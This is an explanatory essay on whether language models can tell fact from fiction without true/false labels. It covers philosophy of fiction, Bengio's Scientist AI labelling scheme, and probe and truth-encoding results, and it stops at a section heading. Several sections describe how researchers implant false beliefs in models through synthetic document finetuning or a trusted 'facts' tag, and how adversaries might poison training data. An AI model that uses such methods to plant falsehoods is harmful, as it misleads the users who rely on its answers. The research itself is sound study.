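# Whether language models can learn to tell fact from fiction without true/false labels

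## What would it mean for a language model to tell fact from fiction?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text that people wrote for other purposes, including encyclopedias, advertisements, conspiracy forums and many novels. Some of the writers were right, some were mistaken or lying, and some were making things up for readers who knew it. In training, all of this text takes the same form, as sequences of words to predict. Yet people ask the models about medicines, laws and dates, and want answers that are true in the actual world. How a model could learn to tell fact from fiction without true/false labels is partly a question about statistics and partly about what "true" and "fictional" mean.

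### Learning by predicting text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) traces the idea to Claude Shannon's 1948 work on communication. Early models estimated these probabilities by counting. To judge how likely "Call me Ishmael" was, a program tallied how often "me" followed "Call" in a collection of writing, and how often "Ishmael" followed "me". A modern model replaces the tallies with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network can draw on far longer passages and give sensible probabilities to sequences that never occurred in its training text.

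Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, the log loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that in fact came next, the penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p shrinks towards zero. Summed over a document, these penalties equal minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the document as a whole. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the average that training tries to minimise as

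L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], with x drawn from p,

where p is the distribution that the training text comes from and p̂ is the model's approximation to it. Truth appears nowhere in the formula.

Suppose an encyclopedia has the sentence "Apollo 11 reached the Moon in 1969" and a hoax pamphlet has "Apollo 11 never left a studio in Nevada". If the model gives the last word of each sentence a probability of 0.8, its loss on each word is about 0.22, using natural logarithms. If it gives "Nevada" a probability of only 0.01 because the claim is false, its loss on that word is about 4.6. The loss therefore rewards good prediction of the pamphlet as much as good prediction of the encyclopedia.

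Developers call the first and largest stage of this process pretraining. It produces a base model, which mainly continues text. Finetuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, and it is part of post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Post-training can reward accurate answers, but it starts with a model already trained on its pretraining corpus, and Kalai and colleagues note that any such corpus contains "errors and half-truths". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short companion to their paper, adds that statements in pretraining text have no true/false labels, so the model is trained only on positive examples of fluent language.

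Much of that text is fiction. Roland and So cite Alex Reisner's finding in *The Atlantic* that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training set of Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. OpenAI trained its first GPT model only on a collection of about seven thousand novels.

### Four kinds of text

The simplest case is a true assertion, in which someone presents a claim as true and it is true. A false assertion is also presented as true, but it is false. Its author may have been mistaken or lying, which matters for judging the author later but not for whether the sentence is false.

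The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) gives several reasons why fiction can't be defined as false text. A physics textbook with mistakes in it is not fiction. A historical novelist might invent scenes that, unknown to anyone, match what really happened, and the book would still be a novel. Ordinary novels also contain many true statements about cities, wars and police procedure. The philosopher John Searle located the difference in the author's intentions, since a novelist pretends to assert things without trying to deceive. On accounts based on what an author invites readers to believe, "Jimmy's World", a 1980 *Washington Post* article that Janet Cooke largely made up, is false reporting and not fiction. Harry Deutsch, who defines fiction by the author's inventiveness, considers it a clear case of fiction presented as fact.

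If Searle is right, a language model faces a difficulty, because its training data contains text but not the intentions behind it. No single feature of style or syntax settles the matter either, since writers of non-fiction can use every device of the novel and novelists can add footnotes. The task is still not hopeless. The philosopher Stacie Friend treats fiction and non-fiction as broad genres, in which some features count towards membership and others against it, but none is decisive. Statistical learning is good at weighing many weak cues at once, and there is usually other text about a book, such as reviews and catalogue entries, that can provide more cues.

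There are also claims whose truth a model has no way of knowing. Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it has not seen often enough in training. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model can be expected to get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even when every sentence in the training text is true. (A model that learns to answer "I don't know" can make fewer errors than this.) So a false answer alone is poor evidence that a model has mistaken a novel or a lie for a report, because the model may have lacked the information to answer correctly.

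*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) counts a claim as true for a model if its probability, given what the model has learned, reaches a chosen threshold, as false if the probability of its negation does, and as neither if both fall short. A claim about someone's birthday can therefore be neither for the model, even though the person has a definite date of birth. Claims that are neither in this sense also differ from fiction, although some experiments group the two together. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) counts as "neither" both "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" and "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". A model may have read a great deal about Bikini Bottom, the home of a cartoon sponge, and have every reason to class it as invented. The researchers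 made up Norminsk so that models would have seen nothing like it.

### True in the story, true in the world

A single true/false label works poorly for sentences about fiction. Someone who answers "true" to "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" in a general knowledge test is right. *Telling the Tale* (2020) points out that a passer-by near Baker Street station is also right to tell a naive tourist that the sentence is not true, because Holmes is a fictional character.

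In *Truth in fiction*, the philosopher David Lewis (1978) resolved the conflict by arguing that statements about fiction often carry an unspoken prefix, "in such-and-such fiction". The quiz answer is short for "in the Holmes stories, Holmes lived in Baker Street", which is an ordinary truth about stories that exist. The tourist's question has no such prefix and is about London itself.

Lewis then had to say what makes a prefixed sentence true, given that stories leave most things unsaid. His proposal uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. "In fiction F, A" is true when A holds in the worlds most like ours among those where someone tells F as known fact. Conan Doyle never mentions Holmes's liver, but Holmes has one in the nearest such worlds, so it is true in the stories that he has one. Nothing settles its size, so the stories leave that open. In "The Speckled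 Band", Holmes concludes that a snake came down a bell-rope to kill its victim. If the snake belonged to a species that cannot climb ropes, as some readers have argued, then it cannot climb them in the nearest worlds either, and the proposal makes Holmes wrong in his own story. Lewis therefore offered a variant that measures closeness to the world as the author's community commonly believed it to be. This variant makes Holmes right, but it also has the odd result, as critics noted, that God exists in every Victorian novel that doesn't mention religion.

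Most text about fictional characters, including novels, quiz books and fan sites, leaves out a prefix such as "In the stories". A language model that predicts all this text well will give "Baker Street" a high probability after "Sherlock Holmes lived in", but that probability is almost no evidence of whether the model treats Holmes as a real person. To test this, an experimenter has to ask a question whose answer depends on whether the claim is read with the prefix or without it.

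A model also shouldn't discard everything it reads in a novel, because novels contain facts. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, describes storytelling as a game in which the teller pretends to pass on information and the audience pretends to learn it. He observes that readers bring real knowledge into the game and take some out. Authors often keep the general background of a story consistent with what they believe, so a reader who knows this can learn from it, but can also pick up the author's mistakes. A model should therefore learn selectively from a Holmes story. It might learn about the fog and the railways, but it should not conclude that Holmes existed.

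### Three abilities

Telling fact from fiction involves at least three abilities, and a model could have one without the others.

Recognising that a passage is fiction means judging the text as a whole. A chapter of *War and Peace* is fiction even if it includes the true statement that Napoleon invaded Russia.

To know that an entity is invented, a model has to judge the thing a text describes. An encyclopedia article on Hogwarts is non-fiction about a school that does not exist, so a model that only sorted passages by genre would wrongly treat Hogwarts as real. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, test this knowledge by giving a model the words "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and comparing the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. They use real things such as penicillin, well-known fictions such as the Millennium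 Falcon, and names they coined, such as tavoxidine. The coined names matter because a model might recognise the Millennium Falcon as fictional simply from having often read that the ship comes from a film.

Keeping invented claims out of answers about the real world depends on how a model uses what it has learned. A model might correctly say, when asked, that Roald Dahl invented the snozzberry, and still include it in a list of berries that are safe to eat. This ability protects people who ask the model questions, and it can fail even when the other two work well. Further training can also change any of the three abilities. Nutter and colleagues found that finetuning on documents about one set of invented things can make a model more likely to call unrelated inventions real, an effect they name reality drift.

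### What a model believes, and how to find out

Researchers often write that a model "believes" a claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, mean that the model behaves as if it believes the claim. In this sense, a model believes a claim if it answers and reasons as if the claim were true across many contexts, whether or not the model has any experiences.

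The "many contexts" are the most important part of the definition, because a model could repeat a sentence without treating it as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) check whether a model uses a claim in tasks that only indirectly involve it, whether the claim survives challenge, and whether the model's internal state resembles its state for facts it learned in the ordinary way. One of their false claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and checked which temperature the answers fitted. They also had a second model argue against the claim over several turns.

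A claim can reach a language model through its prompt or its training. The prompt is the text a model receives when someone uses it, and it affects only that conversation. Training changes the model's weights, which affects every later conversation. When Sutradhar and Roger put a false fact in the prompt of an unmodified 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, the model often went along with it but nearly always said where the fact came from. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, prompted claims influenced related tasks, but the model tended to abandon them when challenged. A claim in the prompt still has its source beside it, but most of what a model knows is in its weights, which contain a claim's source only if training happened to store it.

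To study the weights directly, researchers implant a chosen claim through synthetic document finetuning, in which they finetune a model on many machine-written documents that all assume the claim is true. Slocum and colleagues start with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim holds. A language model proposes types of document (news reports, textbook chapters, academic papers), then ideas for each type, and then writes and revises the documents. The team mixes 40,000 of these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trains on the mixture with the pretraining loss. The web pages keep the finetuned model from constantly bringing up the new claim. Because the experimenters know the claim is false and control every document that supports it, they can see what kind of text makes a model believe something.

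The results are usually mixed. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Behaviour in one setting is therefore a weak guide to behaviour in others, which is one reason to examine the model's internals as well.

A probe tests whether a model's activations contain information that separates true statements from false ones. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces as the model processes a sentence. Researchers collect them for many statements already known to be true or false, then train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier is usually linear. It computes w·h + b, where h is the list of activations and w and b are numbers fitted to the examples, and it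 labels a statement true if the result is positive. The vector w then marks a truth direction, a direction in the space of activations along which true and false statements separate. Researchers then try the probe on statements it was not fitted to. Success shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers also still dispute whether the direction tracks truth or only plausibility.

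Probing and finetuning both require access to the weights, so most of the controlled evidence comes from open models, many of them small. Slocum and colleagues worked mainly with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and Sutradhar and Roger with models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. Sutradhar and Roger expect that more capable models, with firmer prior knowledge, may be harder to persuade of a falsehood.

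### The question

A binary source label sorts a text or source into one of two classes, such as true or false, fact or fiction, or verified or merely asserted. If every training document had a reliable label, a model could learn what goes with each class. Ordinary pretraining text contains hints, such as a title page that reads "a novel" or a newspaper's correction, but no systematic labels. The question is whether a model can still learn to represent the truth of a claim, the reliability of a source and whether a text is fiction, and whether patterns in the text, such as consistency among claims, agreement among sources and a source's track record, can substitute for labels.

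## Why not label the training text as true or false?

If ordinary training text has no systematic true/false labels, developers could try to add them. The strongest proposal for doing this is Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory. The system is mainly meant to be safe, by giving honest probabilities and having no goals of its own. The design also adds labels to training text, but marks little of it as true.

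### Recording who said what

Scientist AI would start from the same raw text that developers use for language models today. Before training, a program would rewrite each source as statements that are definitely true or false. Bengio and colleagues call this step contextualization. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, an earlier talk, called it a "truthification pipeline". (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.)

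The step replaces a claim that might be false with a statement that someone made the claim, which is certainly true and easy to confirm. For example, the program turns a claim about gravity, that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, into the statement that this claim appeared in the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions in 2025. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act. It gives the speaker, place and date without asserting anything about whether the speaker was right.

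Most text would end up in the form "someone said X", including tweets and, as Bengio says, even claims in scientific papers. This form also works for sentences that a true/false label does not fit. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is one or the other. Philosophers disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be true, but they can still agree that a particular person said it.

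Bengio and colleagues reserve a different form, factual syntax, for statements made outright rather than attributed to a speaker. Only three kinds of observed record qualify: proven statements, the outputs of executed computations and direct measurements. The program treats every other source as a communication act.

Factual syntax can also state hypotheses that nobody has checked. In this use, "The Earth is flat" names a variable that can be true or false, without labeling the claim as true. The model has to estimate the probability of each value. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarizes the contrast as "someone claimed X is true" versus "X is true".

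### Inferring whether a claim is true

The core of the system is a predictor, which takes a context x and a statement y and returns the probability that y is true. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that y should have once all the evidence is in:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n).

Here D_n is the set of n records, and P_0 is the prior, the probability before seeing any records. Bengio and colleagues want a prior that favours causal accounts of the world that have short descriptions.

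If the predictor only had to predict communication acts, it could just learn to imitate what people write. The design therefore includes an Explainer, a second trained component that proposes possible causes for each record. It can propose many kinds of cause, but when a record reports someone claiming X, one of them must be "X is true". The predictor then has to assign X a probability, which training adjusts according to how well the proposed causes explain the records.

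In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio used the flat Earth to explain the idea. Many people have written that the Earth is flat. One possible cause is that it is flat, and another is that these people belong to a group that shares a false belief. Bayes' rule shows how the explanations compete:

P(flat | posts) / P(round | posts) = P(flat) / P(round) × P(posts | flat) / P(posts | round).

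The first ratio on the right is the odds before the model considers the posts. Everything else in the records about the planet has already pushed those odds close to zero. The second ratio compares how well each hypothesis predicts the posts. If the group would write much the same posts whatever the planet's shape, this ratio is close to 1, and a thousand more posts will barely change the result.

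So Scientist AI would infer whether most claims are true, without anyone labeling them. The pipeline certifies only that someone wrote a flat-Earth post, not that its claims are true. The few statements it certifies as facts give the model some direct practice with factual syntax, and the model's hypotheses have to be consistent with them. After training, a user could ask either what a person would say about X or whether X is true. Bengio expects the first question to get the sort of answer language models give now.

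### What the proposal assumes

Bengio and colleagues are explicit that the case for accuracy depends on assumptions, and three of them matter here.

With enough data, the best explanations of the training text will usually include facts about the world as well as facts about who said what. Bengio and colleagues argue that the state of the world generally causes people's beliefs, which in turn cause what they write. A single fact, such as a property of a chemical compound, can explain what many people wrote in many places, whereas a model without that fact would need a separate explanation for each text. This argument is persuasive for chemistry but weaker for claims that people would repeat equally often whether they were true or false, such as a flattering story about a king's childhood. In such cases the text contains little evidence either way, and the best the system could do is report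 that it is unsure.

The second assumption is that when someone asks whether X is true, the predictor interprets X as the person does. But in fields where training contains no certified facts, a variable called "X is true" might come to mean something close to truth, such as "well-informed people would say X". Bengio and colleagues reply that the same words appear both in the hypothesis and inside the reported claims, and that the variable has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements together. A hidden second meaning would make the model's account of the data longer, and training favours short accounts. This reply is partly convincing, but well-informed people also try to be consistent, so a variable that tracked their opinion would pass many of the same checks. The two meanings differ only where informed opinion is wrong, which is where certified facts are hardest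 to find.

The third assumption is that, as training continues, the predictor's answers get close to the posterior on nearly all the questions users ask. This is a claim about the limit, and it does not specify how much compute is enough. The posterior can itself be wrong if the data are poor, so an answer that is honest in this sense can still be false.

Bengio and colleagues propose ways to test the first two assumptions in a working system. Researchers could read the causes the Explainer suggests and check whether the system's answers about what people claim fit its answers about what is true. They could also ask pairs of questions that differ only in syntax, reword or translate a claim to see whether its probability changes, and check that the system does not accept both a claim and its contradiction. The most informative of these tests is probably to ask factual questions in fields where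 the training data consists almost entirely of communication acts, because the meaning of factual syntax has the least support there.

The 2026 paper reports no such tests because it presents theory and no trained system. It lists what contextualization must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. Bengio and colleagues would not start the full system from an existing language model, but they think finetuning one on contextualized data could provide useful early evidence. LawZero describes the safety case as a formal argument that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

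### Poisoned data and drifting meanings

After the 2025 talk, an audience member asked what would happen if an adversary who knew about the scheme planted false text. Bengio answered that doubtful text would enter the data only as something found on a certain website on a certain date. A planted lie would then be evidence that someone had written it, and the model could look for the reasons. Only data already known to be true would use the factual syntax. He added that developers would have to secure the pipeline, for instance by checking that a page really came from the site named in its record.

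This protects well against a single planted page. Thousands of planted pages under different names are harder to guard against, because the model might treat them as independent reports and infer a common cause in the world. Bengio and colleagues call the protection partial and say it does not rule out attacks that systematically change the training data or target the contextualizing program itself.

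When another questioner asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named the danger that the meaning of the hypotheses drifts during training. He said he had arguments against this but could not completely rule it out, and suggested evaluations that compare the system's understanding of a statement with that of a normal language model. This comparison should catch large changes of meaning, but it would be much less likely to catch a shift from "true" to "what people generally say", because a normal language model may already blur the two. The 2026 paper adds that the system should express uncertainty or decline to answer when the meaning of a hypothesis is poorly anchored.

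### Who decides what is true?

Somebody still has to decide which statements get factual syntax. Besides proofs, computations and measurements, Bengio and colleagues let the pipeline's designers give factual status to some scientific statements, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun, which is neither a theorem nor the reading of a single instrument. Elsewhere they treat published scientific theories as communication acts, so that the system does not have to accept the current consensus. Both choices are reasonable, but someone has to judge which one applies to a given statement. Even a measurement usually reaches a training set because someone reported it, so the same number might count as data in a laboratory's database and as a claim in the abstract of a paper.

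Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, suggested a shortcut for a first version. Existing language models could work out who said what and draw up a list of facts that 99.9 per cent of people would accept, with some human oversight. Bengio replied that this was exactly the plan. This is sensible for a prototype, but it replaces verification with near-universal agreement. It also relies on the judgment of language models, which learned to tell fact from error, as far as they can, from unlabelled text. The labels will be poor if the models do this badly, and may add little if they do it well.

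In the same interview, Bengio also said that most topics on which people would want predictions, such as psychology, history, society or what people actually want, have no ground truth, and usually there is only what people have said. Certified statements would therefore be most plentiful in mathematics and computing, where checking is already easy. A model might learn from them what "true" means for a sum but still have to work out what it means for a claim about why a war began. The rule that "X is true" must always be among the proposed causes is meant to fill this gap.

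### Errors in the labels

Even careful labelling produces mistakes, and a low error rate can still mean that many of the claims labelled false are true. Suppose a team checks 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true and 100 are false. The checkers catch 90 of the false claims and wrongly reject only 5 per cent of the true ones, which is 45 claims. They have then labelled 135 claims false, and a third of those are true. A model that learned to reject all 135 would lose a good deal of true information.

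Bias does more damage than random error. If a model learns to predict labels under the log loss, the best probability it can give is

P(label is "true" | claim),

which equals the probability that the claim is true only if the labels are right. Random mistakes make the model less confident than it should be. Systematic mistakes are worse, because the model can learn them as a rule. If all the checkers share a misconception about nutrition, say, then a model that reproduces the misconception will predict their labels better than a model that knows the facts.

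In Scientist AI, recording a false statement as fact does more harm than recording a true statement as a claim. Bengio and colleagues assume that only true statements enter the data as observations, and the posterior gives every observed statement a probability of 1. If the program records a false statement in factual syntax, contrary evidence cannot lower that probability, and the system has to explain all its other data in ways consistent with the falsehood. When it records a true statement as a claim, the system loses some evidence but can still infer that the statement is true. This is a good reason to treat doubtful sources as communication acts. Bengio and colleagues expect errors to be rare, and recommend checking suspicious records and making the system's answers more cautious where safety is at stake.

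### What should a label cover?

A single true/false label can't accurately describe a document that mixes fact and fiction. Leo Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, for example, describes Napoleon's 1812 invasion of Russia, which happened, but also follows Pierre Bezukhov, a nobleman Tolstoy invented. If a developer labels the whole novel "true", the label is wrong about Pierre, and a model that relies on it will treat him as a real person. If the developer labels it "false", the label is wrong about the invasion. The label "fiction" fits the book but doesn't identify which of its claims are true.

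Labelling each sentence is better, but Tolstoy mixes fact and invention within sentences too. To label "Pierre watched the battle of Borodino" properly, an annotator would have to divide it into at least three claims: that there was a battle at Borodino, which is true; that Pierre existed, which is false; and that Pierre watched the battle, which is true only if we add "in the novel". Tolstoy also breaks off the story to argue that great men do not direct history, and there is no agreed label for that.

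Labeling takes more work as the text is divided more finely. One label per book takes little effort, but an annotator who labels each claim has to read everything, separate what each sentence asserts from what it takes for granted, and check the results one at a time. This is the task that the labels were supposed to teach the model.

Scientist AI avoids part of this difficulty because it can truthfully record that Tolstoy wrote each of these sentences in a novel of the 1860s. However, the design allows only two kinds of record, so the novel is recorded as a communication act, like the tweets and scientific papers. A record may also note whether the speaker was stating a claim about the world. That is hard to decide for a novel, and someone still has to decide how the contextualizing program should handle it. If the program marks Tolstoy's sentences as claims, the model must assign a probability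 to Pierre's existence and find for itself the better explanation, that Tolstoy made him up. If the program does not mark them as claims, nothing in the novel requires the model to consider whether Napoleon invaded Russia, and it has to learn about the invasion from other books.

### Do models learn from the labels?

All of this assumes that labels affect what a model learns from the labelled text. Slocum and colleagues have evidence that they may not. They repeated their synthetic document finetuning of a Llama model, but put a warning at the top of every document that supported the false claim. A short version of the warning stated that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also specified which parts were false.

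The warnings reduced belief only in the most blatant falsehoods, those that contradict basic knowledge of science or history. They had little or no effect on belief in more plausible false claims. A sillier warning, which described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did no better. Yet when the researchers asked models directly whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the warning and recognised that the documents were false. Being able to understand the warning did little to change what the models learned in training.

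This may happen because the log loss rewards the model for predicting the text after the warning, which is written as though the claim were true. To predict that text well, the model has to learn the content of the claim. Little in the finetuning data trains the model not to use that content later in a conversation that has no warning.

Slocum and colleagues found one kind of mark that did keep models from believing a false story. They trained models on conversations that opened with instructions setting out the story, stating that it was false and telling the model to pretend it was true. When tested without the instructions, the models did not believe the story. The researchers suspect that training had changed how the models play a role without changing their ordinary answers. The instructions prevented belief in every type of claim tested when they were used in conversations, but in documents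 they prevented belief only in the blatant falsehoods and weakened belief in the other claims.

Slocum and colleagues also varied how reliable the sources looked. One set of documents attributed the claims to well-known real people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third to no specific source. These changes made no difference to what the model came to believe. Replacing technical language with everyday language did lower belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the researchers could not tell which change had lowered belief.

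Training changed the model's beliefs even when the documents looked machine-written to it. Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama model how machine-written a sample of 40 training documents looked. On most topics, it rated them as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as the documents that carried an explicit warning. After training, models rated the documents on the topic they were trained on as more realistic than the original model had, and sometimes as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

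These results are a serious problem for any plan to add labels to text and train as usual. They are weaker evidence against Scientist AI, which would use a different loss and require a separate estimate of whether each claim is true. They also come from finetuning an already trained model on documents that were all consistent about one claim. In a large and varied corpus, text with a warning might fit the rest of the corpus better or worse than text without one, and training might then lead the model to treat the two differently.

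Training can make a mark strongly affect whether a model treats a claim as true. Sutradhar and Roger finetuned Qwen3-8B on text in which a false claim appeared inside a tag named "facts", followed by a document that treated the claim as true. They then put new false claims in the tag and measured how often the model answered as if a claim were true without citing the tag as its source. The rate was 0.09 before this training, 0.65 after training on 100 claims, and 0.86 after training on 10,000. These new claims came from the same generator as the training claims. The rates also rose for false claims from two public datasets, but stayed lower.

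The word "facts" alone did little to make the untrained model present a claim as its own knowledge. The tag got its effect from the documents that followed it in training, and it worked even though the claims inside it were false. A developer who trains a model to trust such a tag therefore has to control who can write it, because the model may accept a false claim inside the tag as readily as a true one.

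## Why would predicting text teach a model which statements are true?

Probes find truth directions in models that never saw systematic true/false labels, even though the log loss rewards a model as much for predicting a false sentence as for predicting a true one. One explanation is that judging whether a passage is reliable helps a model predict the rest of it. Someone who has just written that the Moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most writers to add that the Earth is flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can give the second a higher probability, which lowers its loss.

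In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) call the idea that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones, the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. If this is right, every passage is roughly either reliable or unreliable, and a model can infer which from what it has read so far, even though nobody labeled the passage.

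### Do false statements cluster?

To test the hypothesis on real text, Ravfogel and colleagues used MAVEN-FACT, a corpus in which annotators judged whether each event mentioned in an article happened. They kept 71,274 mentions from 2,913 articles, all labelled certainly true or certainly false. Of these, 2.09 per cent were certainly false. If the false mentions were scattered at random, both mentions would be false in about 0.044 per cent of pairs. Among pairs from the same article, the figure was 0.09 per cent, about twice as high.

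This clustering is statistically clear but weak. By these figures, if one event in an article is certainly false, the chance that another is also certainly false rises only from about 2 per cent to about 4 per cent.

A more serious problem is that the labels record how a text presents an event, not whether the event happened. In *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the corpus, annotators judged each event from the text alone. They labelled an event certainly false if the text presented it as not having happened. "The army did not attack the city" therefore contains a certainly false event, the attack, even if the sentence is accurate. An attack that never took place would be labelled certainly true if it appeared in a convincing lie. The corpus shows that mentions of events presented as not having happened cluster together, which is only indirect evidence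 about false assertions.

Fact-checking records would be a better test. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (2017) presents about 12,800 short statements that editors at the website PolitiFact rated for truthfulness, with counts of each speaker's past inaccurate statements. Researchers could use such data to test whether a speaker's next statement is more likely to be false after a false one. The answer would depend on which statements PolitiFact chose to check. Individual records are also mixed. One politician in the dataset had 51 statements rated "false" or worse and 33 rated "mostly true".

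### What the hidden bit is worth

Ravfogel and colleagues then built artificial data in which the hypothesis holds by design. Each training example has four tokens: a subject x, an attribute y, a second subject x′ and a second attribute y′. An example might be "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, the program draws both at random from the full list of attributes. Nothing in the wording or the source shows which kind of example it is.

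Suppose a model has memorised the correct attribute for every subject and now has to predict y′. Let A be the number of possible attributes. If the model knows that the example is true, it predicts y′ with certainty and has no loss. If it knows that the example is false, every attribute is equally likely and its loss is log A. Its average loss is

L(with bit) = (1 − ρ) log A.

A model that ignores the bit has to make the same forecast in both cases. Its best forecast gives the correct attribute a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/A, which is close to ρ when A is large, and gives each other attribute (1 − ρ)/A. The loss is then about −log ρ on a true example and log A − log(1 − ρ) on a false one, so the average is

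L(without bit) ≈ −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) log A.

The terms in log A cancel when we subtract, and the gain from knowing the bit is

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

This is the binary entropy of ρ, the average uncertainty about a yes/no question whose answer is "yes" with probability ρ. With logarithms to base 2, the gain comes out in bits:

| Share of true examples (ρ) | Saved on each true example | Saved on each false example | Average gain |
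|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

Training therefore rewards tracking truth most when half the text is unreliable, and only weakly when nearly all of it is accurate. When 99% of the text is accurate (ρ = 0.99), most of the gain from tracking truth comes from the 1% of examples that are false, where a model that predicts from memory incurs a large loss.

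The model can infer the bit from the first half of the example. If y is the wrong attribute for x, the example must be false, and if y is correct, the example is almost certainly true, because a random draw from several hundred attributes would rarely produce the right one.

### How a small network computes the bit

To see how a network could make this comparison, Ravfogel and colleagues studied a simple transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It has a single layer with one attention head, the component that lets each position in a text draw on earlier positions. Here the head averages the contributions of the tokens so far. A learned table of weights, W, determines what each token contributes. The last step, normalisation, treats the resulting list of numbers as a vector and divides it by its length, so that every vector ends up the same length.

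Training produced a regular pattern in W. When the model reads a subject, W raises the output score of the attribute stored for it and subtracts the subject's own marker. When the model reads an attribute, W adds the marker of the subject it belongs to and lowers the attribute's own output score:

W e(x) = −α₁ e(x) + β₁ u(g(x))

W e(y) = α₂ e(g⁻¹(y)) − β₂ u(y).

e is a token's marker, u is an attribute's output score, g(x) is the correct attribute of x, and g⁻¹(y) is the subject that y belongs to. The αs and βs are positive numbers that set the strength of each effect.

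Suppose all four strengths equal 1. After "capital of France, Paris", the subject adds −1 to the marker for France and +1 to the score for Paris, while the attribute adds +1 to the marker for France and −1 to the score for Paris, so the contributions cancel. After "capital of France, Rome", the attribute's contributions go to Italy and Rome instead, so nothing cancels and four numbers of size 1 remain. Their squares sum to 4. In general, the squared length of the summed contributions is greater for a mismatch than for a match by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

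A difference in length does not by itself create a truth direction, because a linear probe only adds up weighted numbers. Before normalisation, the lists for "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" have the same total as the lists for "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris", so no set of weights can put both true statements above a threshold and both false ones below it.

Normalisation removes this obstacle. Each list also contains a constant that marks the token's position, and dividing by a greater length shrinks this constant more. With all the strengths at 1, and the other position effects cancelling out, the constant becomes about 0.71 after a true statement and 0.58 after a false one, so a probe can separate the two from that number alone. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the outputs at the first attribute are not linearly separable without normalisation, and that normalisation makes them separable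 when the weights follow this pattern.

The same division also changes what the model predicts next. After a true statement, which agrees with what the model has stored, the leftover numbers are smaller, so normalisation leaves the output scores larger and the model puts more probability on the stored answer for the second subject. After a false statement, the scores are closer together, so the probability is spread more evenly across the possible answers.

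### Memorising first, encoding truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues next trained a version in which the network also learned its token representations and attention patterns. They used 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of 128 examples. It gave the memorised answer a probability close to 1 even in false examples, where that answer was usually wrong.

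The truth encoding appeared much later and quite suddenly, after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the model began to lower its confidence in the stored answer when the first statement was false. By then it had seen about a million examples, only about 10,000 of them false. This order makes sense because a model cannot compare a claim with its memory until it has memorised something. Once it has memorised the facts, it can gain only 0.08 bits per example from the truth bit.

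Making falsehoods rarer delayed the second phase but did not prevent it, even when 99.9 per cent of examples were true. When every example was true, the model learned to attend only to the current subject, and no truth encoding appeared. The simpler network, which always averaged over the earlier tokens, formed the comparison even then. The parts of the comparison can therefore come from learning facts alone, but if a network can ignore the context, it needs some false text in training before checking the context improves its predictions.

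The two phases also appeared in models trained on real sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues took simple claims from CounterFact, a dataset of facts with false alternatives, and paired them so that both claims in a pair were true or both were false. Small transformers trained on these pairs first memorised the facts and then separated true from false almost perfectly in their final layer.

### When "true" means "most frequent"

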